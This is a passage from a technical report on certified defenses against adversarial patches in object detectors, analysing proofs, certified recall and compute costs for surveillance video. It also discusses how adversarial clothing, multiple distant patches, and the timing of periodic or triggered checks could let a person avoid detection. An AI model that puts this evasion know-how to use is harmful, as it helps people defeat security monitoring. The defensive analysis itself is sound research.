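The masked box has an area of 220 × 240 = 52,800 pixels, so the base box must cover more than 31,680 of them. Only 4,800 pixels of the masked box lie outside the person's true box. The attacker can therefore remove this detection of the person only by creating another one, with a base box that covers more than 31,680 − 4,800 = 26,880 pixels of the true box, or 28% of it.

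The general condition is

(τ × |b_m| − |b_m \ b_gt|) / |b_gt| > T

where τ is the filtering threshold of 0.6, b_gt is the person's true box, and b_m \ b_gt is the part of the masked box outside it. T is the share of the person that the output must cover. The published results mostly use T = 0, which means that any overlap counts.

If a masked box meets this condition, the person stays in the output whatever else the attacker does. Step 3 either discards the box because of a base box that covers more than T of the person, or keeps it. If step 3 keeps the box, the box itself covers enough of the person (half, in the example), and merging can only make it larger.

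A person counts as certified if, for every permitted patch position, at least one mask covers the patch and still lets the detector produce a box that meets the condition. Unlike in PatchCleanser's proof, mistakes under the other masks don't matter. But the mask that covers the patch may also hide much of the person. If the patch is on the chest, the proof depends on whether the detector can recognise someone from the waist down or from the head alone.

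More lines help because the mask can fit more closely around the patch. With thirty lines in each direction, one horizontal line is at 308, only three pixels below the patch. The mask then leaves 61% of the person's height visible, up from 50%. If the patch were on a wall to the right, many masks would cover it without covering any of the person.

Certification takes no more detector passes than running the defense. When a mask covers the patch, the detector gives the same result as it would on the original image with the same mask, so the researchers can run it once on each masked copy and reuse the boxes for every patch position. The remaining steps are geometric calculations. As with PatchCleanser, an operator can't certify live frames.

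### What counts as a detection

A box that covers only part of the person can satisfy the guarantee. In the example, the output box contains only the lower body. That is enough for an alert that someone has entered a room, but not for a system that compares faces. The box may also change size from frame to frame as different masks succeed, which makes it harder for a simple tracker to link the boxes.

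Crowds cause a further problem. Suppose a hidden person stands partly behind someone the detector can see. If the visible person's box covers more than 60% of the masked box, step 3 treats the two as duplicates and discards the masked box. The system then reports one person instead of two, but the hidden person still counts as detected under the proof because the visible person's box overlaps them.

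A stricter T would help in both cases, but fewer people would meet it. T also can't exceed the filtering threshold, τ, because even a masked box that fits the person perfectly guarantees only 60% coverage if τ is 0.6. Raising τ strengthens the guarantee but leaves more duplicates in the output.

Coverage also doesn't measure how tightly the box fits. Xiang and colleagues point out that a box around the entire image covers every object completely. A defense could meet the formal requirement by drawing such a box whenever it detected a possible attack, without showing where the objects were. They therefore also developed a version that guarantees intersection over union, which is lower for boxes that are too large. This version takes the same number of passes but works only for far-patches, because a mask that covers a pattern on the person also cuts off part of the person.

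ObjectSeeker's guarantee is still stronger than DetectorGuard's. It covers the label, so a patch can't cause a certified person to be labeled as something else, and it never substitutes an alert for a detection. ObjectSeeker also certifies considerably more objects, as long as the operator has the compute to run enough passes.

### Passes and running times

By default, ObjectSeeker uses thirty lines in each direction, which produces 120 masked copies of each frame. Processing these and the unmasked image takes 121 passes per frame. With ten lines in each direction, it takes 41. The share of certified objects rises with the number of lines, but the gain is very small beyond thirty.

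ObjectSeeker makes the same number of passes for every frame because, unlike PatchCleanser, it has no second round that an attacker could trigger. A pattern that produced many boxes could lengthen only the filtering and merging.

The published running times are for ten lines, using the YOLOR detector and the VOC photographs on NVIDIA RTX A4000 cards. The last column multiplies the time by the number of cards to give the processing capacity each image uses.

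| Image size | Cards | Time per image | Card time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1280 pixels | 1 | 770.6 ms | 771 ms |
| 1280 pixels | 8 | 117.4 ms | 939 ms |
| 640 pixels | 8 | 39.6 ms | 317 ms |

The defense runs 6.6 times as fast on eight cards as on one, so some capacity is wasted. Halving the image size triples that speed and barely reduces the share of certified objects. Shrinking the images further, to 320 pixels, reduces that share by almost a third.

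At 640 pixels, ObjectSeeker takes about 40 milliseconds per image, fast enough for live video at 25 frames a second. But this speed requires eight workstation cards for one stream, and ten lines instead of the default thirty. If the time grows in proportion to the number of passes, the default setting would take about 2.3 seconds per image on one card at 1280 pixels. On eight cards at 640 pixels, it would process eight or nine frames a second.

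Xiang and colleagues suggest using the defense on recorded video when security is critical. An investigator who searches last night's footage doesn't need an answer within 40 milliseconds. Each frame takes as much computation as it would in live video, but the investigator can choose which recordings to process.

DetectorGuard is the better choice for a small computing budget. It had higher certified recall than ObjectSeeker when running time was less than about 20 times that of an undefended detector. Above that, ObjectSeeker overtook it and eventually led by a wide margin. At 20 times the running time, ObjectSeeker can use about five lines in each direction, which leave large gaps between masks. DetectorGuard needs only about twice as much computing as an undefended detector, and an operator who uses ten times as much gains little from the extra computing. The comparison somewhat favors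 DetectorGuard because it counts alerts as successes and ignores wrong labels.

These figures all assume a single patch. Two people in patterned shirts would count as two patches, and against two, ObjectSeeker must combine its masks in pairs, as PatchCleanser does. In a small test on 200 images, the researchers started from 40 masks, which form 780 pairs. Some pairs are redundant (blanking out two left-hand parts is the same as blanking out the larger one), but several hundred distinct combinations remain, and each requires a pass. Zheng and colleagues call this growth in computation a significant barrier to wider use. Their benchmark gives results for both certified defenses against one and two patches, but not against three.

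### Certified detectors since 2023

No later defense appears to have replaced ObjectSeeker. Zheng and colleagues included two certified defenses, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, in their 2025 benchmark. They ran ObjectSeeker with its original settings of thirty lines and a filtering threshold of 0.6.

Most new work on certified patch defenses, including HiCert and PatchDEMUX, still concerns classifiers. *CertMask* (2025) looks for the most efficient way to cover an image with masks. *MRCert* (2026) tries to certify images that may already contain a patch, which would address one of the main limits on using these proofs after installation. But its proof applies to a predicted label, and protecting a detector would require a replacement for the agreement between labels.

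Liu and colleagues test complete, modern detectors, including non-maximum suppression, but against a different threat. They add tiny random changes to the whole image, at most 2 steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale, and measure how often an object disappears. With 37,000 samples, their method can establish with 98% confidence that such noise hides the object at most 2% of the time. This result is weak evidence about an attacker who prints a pattern, because a patch changes some pixels completely and its designer searches for the rare input that works instead of drawing one at random. Engineers also do this sampling in advance, so it doesn't protect the detector while it runs.

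Two other papers use the language of certification but don't offer a new certified detector of this kind. *ARES* (2025) is a scheduling framework for vehicles that activates robust detection selectively and processes up to 8.9 times as many frames per second as its baseline. Any guarantee therefore also depends on activating the defense in time. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) reports improved "provable robustness" for a detector with an added layer that recognises patches. The researchers trained it on attacked images. Such training can make a detector much harder to fool with few or no extra passes, but it doesn't by itself guarantee that the detector will withstand a pattern it has never seen.

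## What the guarantee covers when the pattern is on clothing

A certified defense for detectors protects only some of the people in view. Certified recall measures this as the share of labelled objects that pass the certification check at every permitted patch position.

In their main results, Xiang and colleagues set T, the share of an object that the output must cover, to 0. Even a correctly labelled box that contains only a shoe is therefore enough. They also adjust the detector's confidence threshold so that the system finds 80% of the objects in unattacked VOC photographs, or 60% in the harder COCO scenes. A certified recall of 20% on VOC thus means about a quarter of the objects the system would normally find.

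### One small patch

The table gives certified recall for the YOLOR detector against one square patch covering 1% of the image. KITTI is a dataset of street scenes from self-driving car research, with labels for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

| Collection | Defense | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ObjectSeeker | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| VOC | DetectorGuard | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
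| COCO | ObjectSeeker | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| COCO | DetectorGuard | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| KITTI | ObjectSeeker | 82.3% | 48.9% | 10.3% |
| KITTI | DetectorGuard | 24.2% | 8.3% | 0.7% |

A pattern on clothing is an over-patch, so the last column applies. Even against one small patch, ObjectSeeker's proof covers fewer than one object in five on VOC and about one in ten on KITTI. A different detector, built on the Swin vision transformer, gave similar over-patch results of 22.5% on VOC, 11.7% on COCO and 10.5% on KITTI.

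Xiang and colleagues count a patch as an over-patch if any of its pixels fall inside the object's box. They found that certified recall was the same whether the attacker could use every location in the image or only over-patch locations. An operator worried about both posters and shirts should therefore also use the last column.

DetectorGuard's figures again count alerts as successes and ignore wrong labels. When Xiang and colleagues dropped the label requirement for ObjectSeeker too, its over-patch recall rose to 21.5% on VOC and 18.1% on COCO. DetectorGuard also raised false alerts on 5.2% of unattacked VOC images and 2.4% of unattacked COCO images. Xiang and Mittal's original tests of DetectorGuard used a different detector and a smaller patch, covering 0.6% of the image. They reported over-patch recall of 7.5% on VOC and about 2% on the other two collections.

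None of these figures is for people alone, and results vary greatly between types of object. DetectorGuard certified about 60% of the dogs in VOC against a close-patch, roughly three times its average for all objects. Xiang and Mittal found that results are generally better for types of object that take up more of the image. Certified recall for people on a particular camera could therefore be well above or below the published averages, depending partly on how close they come to the camera.

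### From a box to an identity

Xiang and colleagues suggest that T = 0 could be enough for counting objects. Identifying someone requires the box to contain more of the person, but the guarantee for clothing weakens quickly as T rises. Averaged over values of T, ObjectSeeker's certified recall on VOC is 34.5% for far-patches but only 4.35% for over-patches.

Both averages include values of T above the filtering threshold of 0.6, where no object can pass. This accounts for nearly all of the fall from 58.9% to 34.5% for far-patches. The fall from 18.0% to 4.35% for over-patches is proportionally much steeper because the masks that cover the pattern also hide part of the person.

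The proof also doesn't cover what happens after detection. If ObjectSeeker finds a certified person in a patterned shirt, the software cuts that person out of the original frame, pattern included, and passes the picture to the networks that describe faces and bodies. The pattern could still affect those networks. The system would still record that someone was present, but it might match them to the wrong person or to nobody.

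### Small figures and large garments

The 1% limit is a share of the image, not of the person, so it is a poor measure for patterns on clothing. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, 1% is a square 144 pixels wide, which can completely cover a standing person up to 144 pixels tall, or about 13% of the frame's height.

A person 228 pixels tall, in a box 91 pixels wide, takes up about the same area as the patch. If the patch is centred on their waist, only the top 42 and bottom 42 pixels remain visible, little more than the head and lower legs.

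Many people in a wide surveillance view cover only a small part of the image. In COCO, 47.2% of objects cover less than 1% of the image, compared with 9.7% in VOC. Xiang and colleagues give COCO's many small objects as a reason for the low over-patch results. Xiang and Mittal found that 44.6% of objects in KITTI cover less than 0.6% of the image.

For distant people, the test is harder than a real attack with clothing. A shirt appears smaller as its wearer moves away, so it still leaves the head and legs visible. For people close to the camera, the test is too easy. The person in the worked example for ObjectSeeker had a box of 200 by 480 pixels in an image of 1,100 by 660. Zhang and colleagues give the usual size of a printed patch in earlier research as a square with sides one-fifth as long as the diagonal of the person's box. For this person:

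- The usual patch is 104 pixels wide and covers 1.5% of the image.
- The enlarged patch that defeated one of the empirical defenses is 156 pixels wide and covers 3.4%.
- A rectangle around a shirt and trousers, from neck to ankles, covers about 10%.

All three exceed the 1% limit, so a certificate for a 1% patch does not cover them. Xiang and colleagues also tested larger patches, including some that covered more than 10% of the image. Over-patch recall fell gradually as the patch grew, while far-patch and close-patch recall barely changed. Shape mattered less than size, with over-patch recall ranging from 16.8% to 21.3% for rectangles that covered 1% of the image and varied from very wide to very tall.

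A more relevant test would use a patch the size and shape of a garment and keep it on the wearer's body. Running this test on ObjectSeeker would require changing only the certification check. The test would be easier to pass than the published one in one respect, because an attacker can't move a shirt to cover the wearer's face. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Xiang and Mittal report results for such a test.

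The result probably depends on how much of the body the garment covers. If the pattern is on a shirt, ObjectSeeker can blank out everything above the hem and try to detect the person from the legs, which make up nearly half of someone's height. This doesn't work if a counter or a parked car hides the legs.

If a person wears a patterned shirt and trousers, any mask that covers the whole outfit leaves little visible except the head or the feet. If the head takes up an eighth of the person's height and a third of their width, a box around it covers about 4% of the true box. Even if the detector reports a person from the head alone, the filtering threshold of 0.6 reduces the guaranteed coverage to about 2.5%, which passes at T = 0 but fails at T = 0.05.

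Attackers already have outfits like this. Besides the shirt and trousers that Zhang and colleagues made, *PBCAT* (2025) describes clothing that repeats a pattern across the fabric so the pattern works from many angles.

### More than one patch

Xiang and colleagues tested two patches on 200 images. Each patch covered 0.5% of the image, so the total area matched that in the main tests. Certified recall on VOC was 51.7% for far-patches, 24.6% for close-patches and 5.1% for over-patches.

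The test covered only about one in 2,500 of the possible combinations of patch positions. An object that passed might fail for an unchecked combination, so the recall for these images under a full check could be lower than 5.1% but not higher.

Xiang and Mittal found a similar drop for DetectorGuard. Replacing one patch with two smaller ones of about the same total area reduced over-patch recall from 8.7% to 3.1%, while far-patch recall stayed at 27.3%. They tested 50 images using one-sixteenth of the possible position combinations and assumed an ordinary detector that makes no mistakes on unattacked images.

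One argument is that extra patches are less of a problem than these results suggest. A detector relies mostly on the pixels around an object, so several patches work best when they are close to that object and therefore to one another. A defender can then treat them as one larger patch. This is reasonable for a shirt and trousers on one person, although the combined patch then covers far more than 1% of the image.

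*Object Seek-and-Hide* (Oonishi and Nakai, 2024) showed that ObjectSeeker protects much less well when an attacker places several patches away from the object. The shape of ObjectSeeker's masks helps explain why. Each mask blanks out everything on one side of a line, so if there is a patch near each corner of the image, a mask can cover only two of them unless it blanks out nearly the whole image. The remaining patches can still affect the detector in almost every masked copy. Someone who can put up posters might create this arrangement, but one person in a patterned shirt can't.

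### People the proof doesn't cover

A person without a certificate isn't necessarily hidden. The proof must hold for any pixel values, but an attacker can only use colours a printer can reproduce, on cloth that wrinkles, under lighting they may not control. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their certification too cautious for physical attacks. The proof must also hold for the worst position on the body, which may be somewhere nobody would wear a pattern.

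Tests by Zhang and colleagues show how much printing can weaken an attack. The team designed clothes to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, then tested them on the same detector with the defense that smooths sharp changes in pixel values. On computer-generated images of the clothes, the defended detector failed almost completely, with an average precision of 0.9 out of 100. But when people wore the printed clothes, it missed the wearers in only 28% of images. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

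The researchers made up for much of this loss by designing another set of clothes against three versions of the detector at once, one undefended and two with defenses other than smoothing. The detector that used smoothing still missed people in the new clothes in 83% of images.

Distance and camera angle also affect detection. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch and found that average precision rose from 60 to 85 as the distance grew to nine metres. The defenses they tested did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of head-on. Zhang and colleagues found that most defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, probably because less of the pattern was visible.

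The most direct evidence on certified defenses comes from Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*. They photographed people holding printed patches in 14 situations and tested whether several defenses, including ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, could tell attacked images from ordinary ones. They scored each defense by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of attacked images the defense flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

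Across seven combinations of attack and detector, each with 280 attacked photographs, ObjectSeeker's F1 scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 and DetectorGuard's from 0.32 to 0.59. An F1 of at least 0.80 means that ObjectSeeker flagged at least two-thirds of the attacked images in every combination, far above its certified over-patch recall of 10% to 18%.

The two measures differ, however. ObjectSeeker doesn't issue alerts itself, so Feng and colleagues presumably treated an extra box from the masked copies as a sign of an attack. An extra box shows that the masks changed the result, but the defense may not have found the right person. Across all the digital and physical tests, ObjectSeeker also flagged 28.2% of unattacked images, compared with 15.5% for DetectorGuard, so some of ObjectSeeker's correct flags may have been luck.

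The patches were also easier to counter than clothing designed to defeat ObjectSeeker would be. Feng and colleagues designed adaptive attacks against their own defense and one other, but not against either certified defense. A held patch leaves more of the body visible than a full outfit does. Some of the patches came from the method that produces repeating patterns for clothing, and ObjectSeeker scored at least 0.87 against these. But such a pattern might be harder to counter on a full outfit, because a mask that hides half the outfit leaves complete copies of the pattern on the other half.

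Nobody appears to have published a test of ObjectSeeker or DetectorGuard against people wearing patterned clothing. ObjectSeeker may well detect many of these people even when its proof doesn't cover them, but the operator is then relying on an empirical defense that takes as much computation as a certified one.

An operator can't treat an 18% certified recall as an independent 18% chance of certified detection in every video frame. The frames show the same clothes and often a similar pose, so the defense may fail in many of them for the same reason. Video may still improve the odds when someone walks towards a camera, because they take up more of the image with each step and ObjectSeeker certifies a larger share of large objects. But the pattern grows in the image too, and may exceed the size limit just as the wearer becomes easier to detect.

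## Ways to cut the number of runs

ObjectSeeker's default setting runs the detector 121 times on every frame. Much of that work is repetitive because neighbouring masks leave nearly the same picture visible, and frames a fifth of a second apart show nearly the same scene. Researchers have tried to reduce the work within each frame by changing the network or the masks. An operator can also run the defense less often.

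### Running most of the network once

PatchCleanser runs the whole network on each masked copy of the image. PatchCURE, which Xiang and colleagues designed to reduce this computation, applies the masks partway through the network. The layers before that point run once per image and produce a grid of features. The defense then masks this grid, so only the remaining layers run again for each mask.

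Masking features instead of pixels would break the proof in an ordinary network. A vision transformer divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid of blocks, and each layer lets every block draw on all the others. After one layer, a patch may have affected every feature in the grid, so a mask would have to hide them all to remove its influence. PatchCURE therefore gives the early layers small receptive fields by letting blocks exchange information only within a small group, such as one column of the grid.

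The same formula as in DetectorGuard then limits how many features a patch can corrupt along one side of the grid:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

With a patch 32 pixels wide (p) and groups one column wide, the receptive field (r) and the spacing between fields (s) are both 16 pixels. The patch can then corrupt at most three of the 14 columns, since (p + r − 1)/s is 47/16, which rounds up to 3. A mask three columns wide fits in 12 positions, and at least one covers every column the patch has corrupted. PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking and its proof then work as before, except that the masks cover features instead of pixels.

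The saving depends on how many of the 12 layers in ViT-B, the transformer used in these tests, run before the masks are applied. If all 12 run first, each masked copy needs only a final averaging and classification step, which takes almost no time. If none do, the whole network runs again for every mask, as in PatchCleanser, and the choice of group affects only the shape of the masks. The table gives results on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Without a defense, ViT-B processes 191.7 images a second and labels 83.7% correctly.

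| Group of blocks | Layers that run once | Images per second | Cost multiplier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two columns | 12 | 189.9 | 1.0 | 78.3% | 44.2% |
| Two columns | 11 | 109.0 | 1.8 | 79.1% | 45.9% |
| Two columns | 9 | 58.4 | 3.3 | 80.0% | 46.7% |
| Two columns | 6 | 34.4 | 5.6 | 81.8% | 47.5% |
| Two columns | 0 | 19.7 | 9.7 | 82.2% | 47.8% |
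| One column | 12 | 182.0 | 1.1 | 76.3% | 47.1% |
| One column | 0 | 8.3 | 23 | 82.5% | 53.8% |
| Square of 2 by 2 | 12 | 158.1 | 1.2 | 71.3% | 46.8% |
| Square of 2 by 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 96 | 82.5% | 61.6% |

The fastest version is almost as fast as the undefended model and certifies more images than any of the voting methods. The most robust version certifies 17 points more than the fastest but takes about 95 times as long. Most of that gain comes from using smaller masks, which hide a square instead of whole columns. With two-column groups, moving the masks from the end of the network to the beginning increases the running time tenfold and adds only 3.6 points.

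The fast version also mislabels about a third more unattacked images than the undefended transformer does (21.7% compared with 16.3%).

Extra patches also barely slow the defense down when each mask takes little computation. Against two patches, PatchCleanser needs hundreds of passes, but PatchCURE repeats only its last step for each pair of masks. With 2 by 2 groups, PatchCURE certified 34.9% of images against two patches, each covering 2% of the image, and still processed 164.6 images a second.

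Larger patches are more of a problem, and Xiang and colleagues found that the fastest version was the most sensitive to patch size. The formula explains why. If the groups are two columns wide, a patch 96 pixels wide can corrupt eight of the 14 columns. The mask then hides 57% of the image, while a square that just fits over the patch would hide 18%. This is a serious weakness against adversarial clothing, which can cover a large area of the image when the wearer is close to the camera.

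### From classifiers to detectors

These results are all for image classifiers, and nobody appears to have published a version of PatchCURE for detectors. In October 2026, *MRCert* still treated PatchCURE as the state of the art for classifiers.

A simple calculation shows how much a detector version might save. Suppose a share a of the detector's computation comes before the masks and runs once. ObjectSeeker's 121 passes would then cost as much as

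a + 121 × (1 − a)

ordinary passes. If half the computation comes first, the multiplier is 61. At 90% it is 13, and at 99% it is 2.2. To get close to the cost of an undefended detector, almost the entire network would have to work with small receptive fields.

Using a network with a 32-pixel receptive field would probably make the detector much worse at finding people. Someone near the camera may be several hundred pixels tall, so a field that small covers only a sleeve or part of a face. DetectorGuard already uses a network of this kind, but only in a supporting role, because it misses so many objects. The masks would also have to be wider than the patch by about the width of the receptive field. For a pattern on clothing, this would hide even more of the wearer.

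An operator also couldn't add such a defense to an existing detector, because PatchCURE needs a specially trained network. ObjectSeeker works with any detector as it is.

### One round of masks

*CertMask*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, uses an ordinary classifier and drops PatchCleanser's second round. It places its masks so that a fixed number of them cover every possible patch position. In the main tests that number is six. The classifier labels each masked copy, and three rules decide the result:

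1. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly six times, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most common label.

The second rule assumes that the six masks covering the patch produce the right label and that the attacker controls all the others. The paper claims that the number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas for PatchCleanser it grows with the square of that number. It reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser. If both claims held, the defense would need less computation than PatchCleanser and protect more images.

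The claim about cost is misleading because CertMask uses far more masks. For an image of width L, masks of width M and a patch of width p, six-fold coverage takes

⌈3L / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈2L / (M − p)⌉

masks. The main test used images 224 pixels wide, masks 48 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, which gives 42 × 28 = 1,176. Each mask takes one pass. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs only 36 passes when the labels agree.

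*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) counts at most 666 passes for PatchCleanser, rather than 1,296, because the defense can reuse the result for each pair of masks. CertMask's 1,176 passes are therefore 33 times as many as PatchCleanser needs on an easy image and nearly twice as many as it needs on the hardest one. At the speed of the undefended transformer above, 1,176 passes would take about six seconds. *CertMask* gives no running times.

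Larger masks would reduce the number of runs, but they also reduce certified accuracy. In one test, it fell from 76% with masks 40 pixels wide to 62% with masks 120 pixels wide. If that test also used a 32-pixel patch, the 120-pixel masks would cut the number of runs to 48, with about the same certified accuracy as PatchCleanser gets with 36 masks.

A more basic problem with the voting rule is that one extra correct label can make the defense return the wrong answer. Suppose an attacker's patch makes the classifier label a picture of a dog "cat" in every copy except the six where a mask covers the patch. "Dog" appears exactly six times, so the second rule returns it. If the classifier labels one more copy correctly, "dog" appears seven times and "cat" 1,169 times. No label then appears exactly six times, so the defense returns "cat".

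The attacker may not have to arrange this. Neighbouring masks in the main test are only five to eight pixels apart, so some of them cover all but a thin strip of the patch. A thin strip is unlikely to fool the classifier, so a typical attack would probably leave more than six correct labels. CertMask's theorems concern how many masks cover a patch and don't show that the voting rule returns the right label.

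Counting the labels differently wouldn't solve this. In the same picture of a dog with a patch in the top left corner, the six masks over that corner produce "dog" and all the others produce "cat". An attacker could produce the same labels from a picture of a cat by putting a patch in the bottom right corner. The six masks in the top left leave that patch visible, so the attacker may be able to get those copies labelled "dog". The defense would then have identical labels for two pictures that need different answers. PatchCleanser's second round can tell them apart. When it keeps the top left mask in place and adds another over the bottom right corner, the cat becomes recognisable again.

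The 75.5% is close to the 74.3% that Minority Reports reaches when alerts count as successes. Both figures may be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under each mask applied alone. Meeting that condition proves that a defense can detect an attack, but not that it can recover the right label. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, CertMask doesn't offer a lower-compute replacement for PatchCleanser.

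### Training the model to expect masks

Better training can reduce how often PatchCleanser needs its second round. A mask over the middle of a traffic sign can hide the digits of a speed limit. In an extreme example from Saxena and colleagues, each of the four central masks made their smaller network misclassify 50% to 59% of signs, so PatchCleanser would need a second round for at least about half of ordinary signs.

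The researchers retrained the network on images covered by pairs of masks from the defense's own mask set, with extra weight on the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 1.7% to 53.5%, and from 4.8% to 60.0% for a larger network. The defense was otherwise unchanged, so the proof still applied. On unattacked images, accuracy with the defense fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points. They don't report how many second rounds the training avoided, since they ran all 666 combinations on every image.

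ObjectSeeker always makes the same number of passes, so training the detector can't reduce them directly. But Xiang and colleagues used detectors with no special training for masked scenes. With a detector trained to find people from only their legs or head, ObjectSeeker might certify more people with the same masks, or about as many people with fewer masks.

### Checking fewer frames

The simplest way to cut the number of runs is to use fewer lines. Using ten in each direction instead of thirty cuts ObjectSeeker's passes by about two-thirds, and the loss in certified recall seems to be small. Xiang and colleagues report a certified recall on VOC of 58.8% with ten lines, apparently for far-patches, and 58.9% with thirty. They also found that over-patch recall was very similar across the numbers of lines they tried.

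They suggest running the defense on only a subset of frames in live systems. The ordinary detector still runs on every analysed frame, and that run also provides ObjectSeeker's unmasked pass. With k lines in each direction and a check on one frame in n, the average cost multiplier is

1 + 4k / n

The last two columns of the table give this multiplier, and the second assumes five analysed frames a second.

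| Frames checked | Time between checks | Thirty lines | Ten lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every frame | 0.2 seconds | 121 | 41 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 second | 25 | 9 |
| 1 in 10 | 2 seconds | 13 | 5 |
| 1 in 50 | 10 seconds | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 300 | 1 minute | 1.4 | 1.1 |

A server with many cameras can check them in turn, so the work arrives at a steady rate. Each check still takes just as long, which delays the result for the frame being checked.

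The guarantee now applies only at the moment of a check. If the operator checks every ten seconds, someone who is in view for three seconds has a 70% chance of passing between checks, even without knowing the schedule. Someone who knows the schedule could do better, so random check times are safer than fixed ones, and they require the same amount of computing.

When someone stays in view for longer, the protection from several checks is harder to estimate, because frames of the same person aren't independent trials. Suppose the proof covers 18% of people in any one frame. Ten checks would cover 1 − 0.82¹⁰ = 86% of people at least once if the frames were independent, but only 18% if every frame gave the same result.

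The true figure is probably in between, but nobody appears to have measured it on video. The more alike the frames are, the less an operator loses by skipping most of them. Checks spread over a whole visit should also be more useful than the same number in quick succession, because the person has time to turn or come closer.

Occasional detections are enough to raise an alert that someone is in a closed building, but not to track that person. The child labour pipeline, for example, might discard someone who appears in only one checked frame. An operator could respond to a detection by checking every frame for the next few seconds, which would add little computation as long as hidden people were rare.

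DetectorGuard is still a reasonable alternative when computing power is most limited. It certifies fewer people than ObjectSeeker, but it can check every frame. With the same amount of computation, ObjectSeeker with thirty lines could check only about one frame in 120, or one every 24 seconds.

### Checking part of the frame

ObjectSeeker runs its detector partly on blank pixels. Each line has two masks, and the parts they leave visible add up to one whole image. Thirty lines in each direction therefore give 120 masked copies but only 60 images' worth of visible pixels. If the detector ran only on the visible part of each copy, and its running time were proportional to the number of pixels, the multiplier would fall from 121 to 61. The proof would still hold if the certification check were run the same way. In practice the saving would be smaller, because running time falls less than the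 number of pixels does. In the ObjectSeeker tests, the detector processed images with a quarter as many pixels only three times as fast.

An operator can save more computing by checking only the part of the view that matters, such as a doorway. A region one-third as wide and one-third as high as the frame has a ninth of its pixels. Only about ten lines in each direction are needed to give the region the same spacing as thirty across the whole frame. The 40 masked copies then take about as much computing as 4.4 full passes, for a multiplier of 5.4. Checking the region in one frame out of five lowers the multiplier to 1.9.

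Checking only a fixed region leaves the rest of the frame unprotected. A check on the door, for example, does not cover someone who climbs through a window. The detector also loses the surrounding scene, which may help it recognise a partly hidden person.

The software can choose the region to check by following people it has already found. When a track suddenly ends in the middle of an open floor, the system can run the check where the person should be. This can help if someone puts on a patterned jacket in view of the camera or turns so that the pattern faces it. But anyone who enters with the pattern already visible may never start a track, which leaves the system with no region to check.

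### Deciding when to check

The software could also run the certified defense only when something looks suspicious. As with ARES, the scheduling framework for vehicles, any proof then covers a person only if the trigger activates the defense. If researchers have tested the trigger only against known attacks, the whole system is an empirical defense, however strong the proof for the certified part.

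A trigger that looks for unusual patterns is especially vulnerable, because an attacker can design a pattern to evade it. Jedi, which locates patches by their high entropy (roughly, how disordered their pixels are), failed against the shirt and trousers made by Zhang and colleagues.

Motion is harder to hide with a printed pattern, because the pixels change as the wearer walks, whatever is on the shirt. A motion trigger could remove nearly all the extra computation in an empty warehouse at night. It would save little in a busy station, where something is always moving, and it might miss someone who stands still or moves very slowly.

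The safest triggers don't depend on the image. A random timer or a door sensor works the same way whatever a visitor is wearing. If the door sensor triggers a check of every frame for the next few seconds, the proof applies in full to those frames, but not to footage of people who come in another way.

The system could use DetectorGuard, which has its own proof, as a trigger and run ObjectSeeker after each alert to find the missing person. If DetectorGuard's false alert rate on video matched the 5.2% on VOC, the extra checks would add 120 × 0.052 = 6.2 to DetectorGuard's multiplier of about 1.9, for a total of about 8. The combination would be guaranteed to find a person only if both proofs covered that person, so it would certify at most 12% of objects in the clothing test.

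Another possible trigger is a certificate for each live frame, so that the defense runs only when the frame might contain an attack. For masking defenses, this takes more computation than it saves. *MRCert* shows that an attacked version of a certified image can never pass PatchCleanser's check, but with 36 masks the check takes up to 666 model runs. MRCert's certificates, which can also cover images that already contain a patch, require combinations of at least three masks. With 36 masks, there are 7,806 combinations of up to three.

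Attackers can also exploit triggers to increase the computing load. An operator who checks one frame in 50 on average needs capacity for only 2.4 extra passes per frame. A poster that sets off the trigger on every frame from one camera would require 120 extra passes per frame, as many as 50 cameras normally need. The system would then have to drop frames or stop checking other cameras.

### Checking stored video

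Investigators can run the defense only on footage they have a reason to examine. At five analysed frames a second, an hour of video from one camera contains 18,000 frames. With thirty lines and images 1280 pixels wide, ObjectSeeker would take about 11.5 hours to check every frame on one workstation card. Checking one frame in 50 first would take about 14 minutes, and the investigator could then check every frame in the most interesting minutes.

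If an operator reviews one hour of each camera's footage per week, the defense runs on one frame in 168, and the average multiplier is 1.7. The operator can also schedule these runs for times when the cards would otherwise be idle.

The investigator may learn that someone was there, but too late to stop them. The investigator also needs a reason to open the recording, such as missing stock or a broken lock. Someone who hides from the detector sets off no alert, and if they leave no other trace, the operator may delete the video before anyone checks it.

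## The bill for thousands of streams

An investigator can run certified detection on one recording overnight with a single graphics card. An operator who wants it on live video needs enough graphics processors (GPUs) to keep up with every stream at once. The number is

GPUs = (streams × analysed frame rate × passes per frame) / (passes per second per GPU)

A stream here is video that software analyses live, which may come from only a small share of an operator's cameras. Many cameras record 25 or 30 frames a second, but the examples below assume the software analyses five. The bill is proportional to this rate, so analysing 25 frames a second would cost five times as much.

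An ordinary detector makes one pass per frame, while ObjectSeeker makes 41 with ten lines in each direction or 121 with thirty. If the operator runs ObjectSeeker on only one frame in 50 and the ordinary detector on the rest, the averages fall to 1.8 and 3.4 passes per frame. The number of passes a GPU can make per second depends on the GPU model, the detector, the image size and the software.

The formula assumes that every GPU is always busy. A real system needs some spare capacity for breakdowns, with or without a defense.

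### One thousand streams

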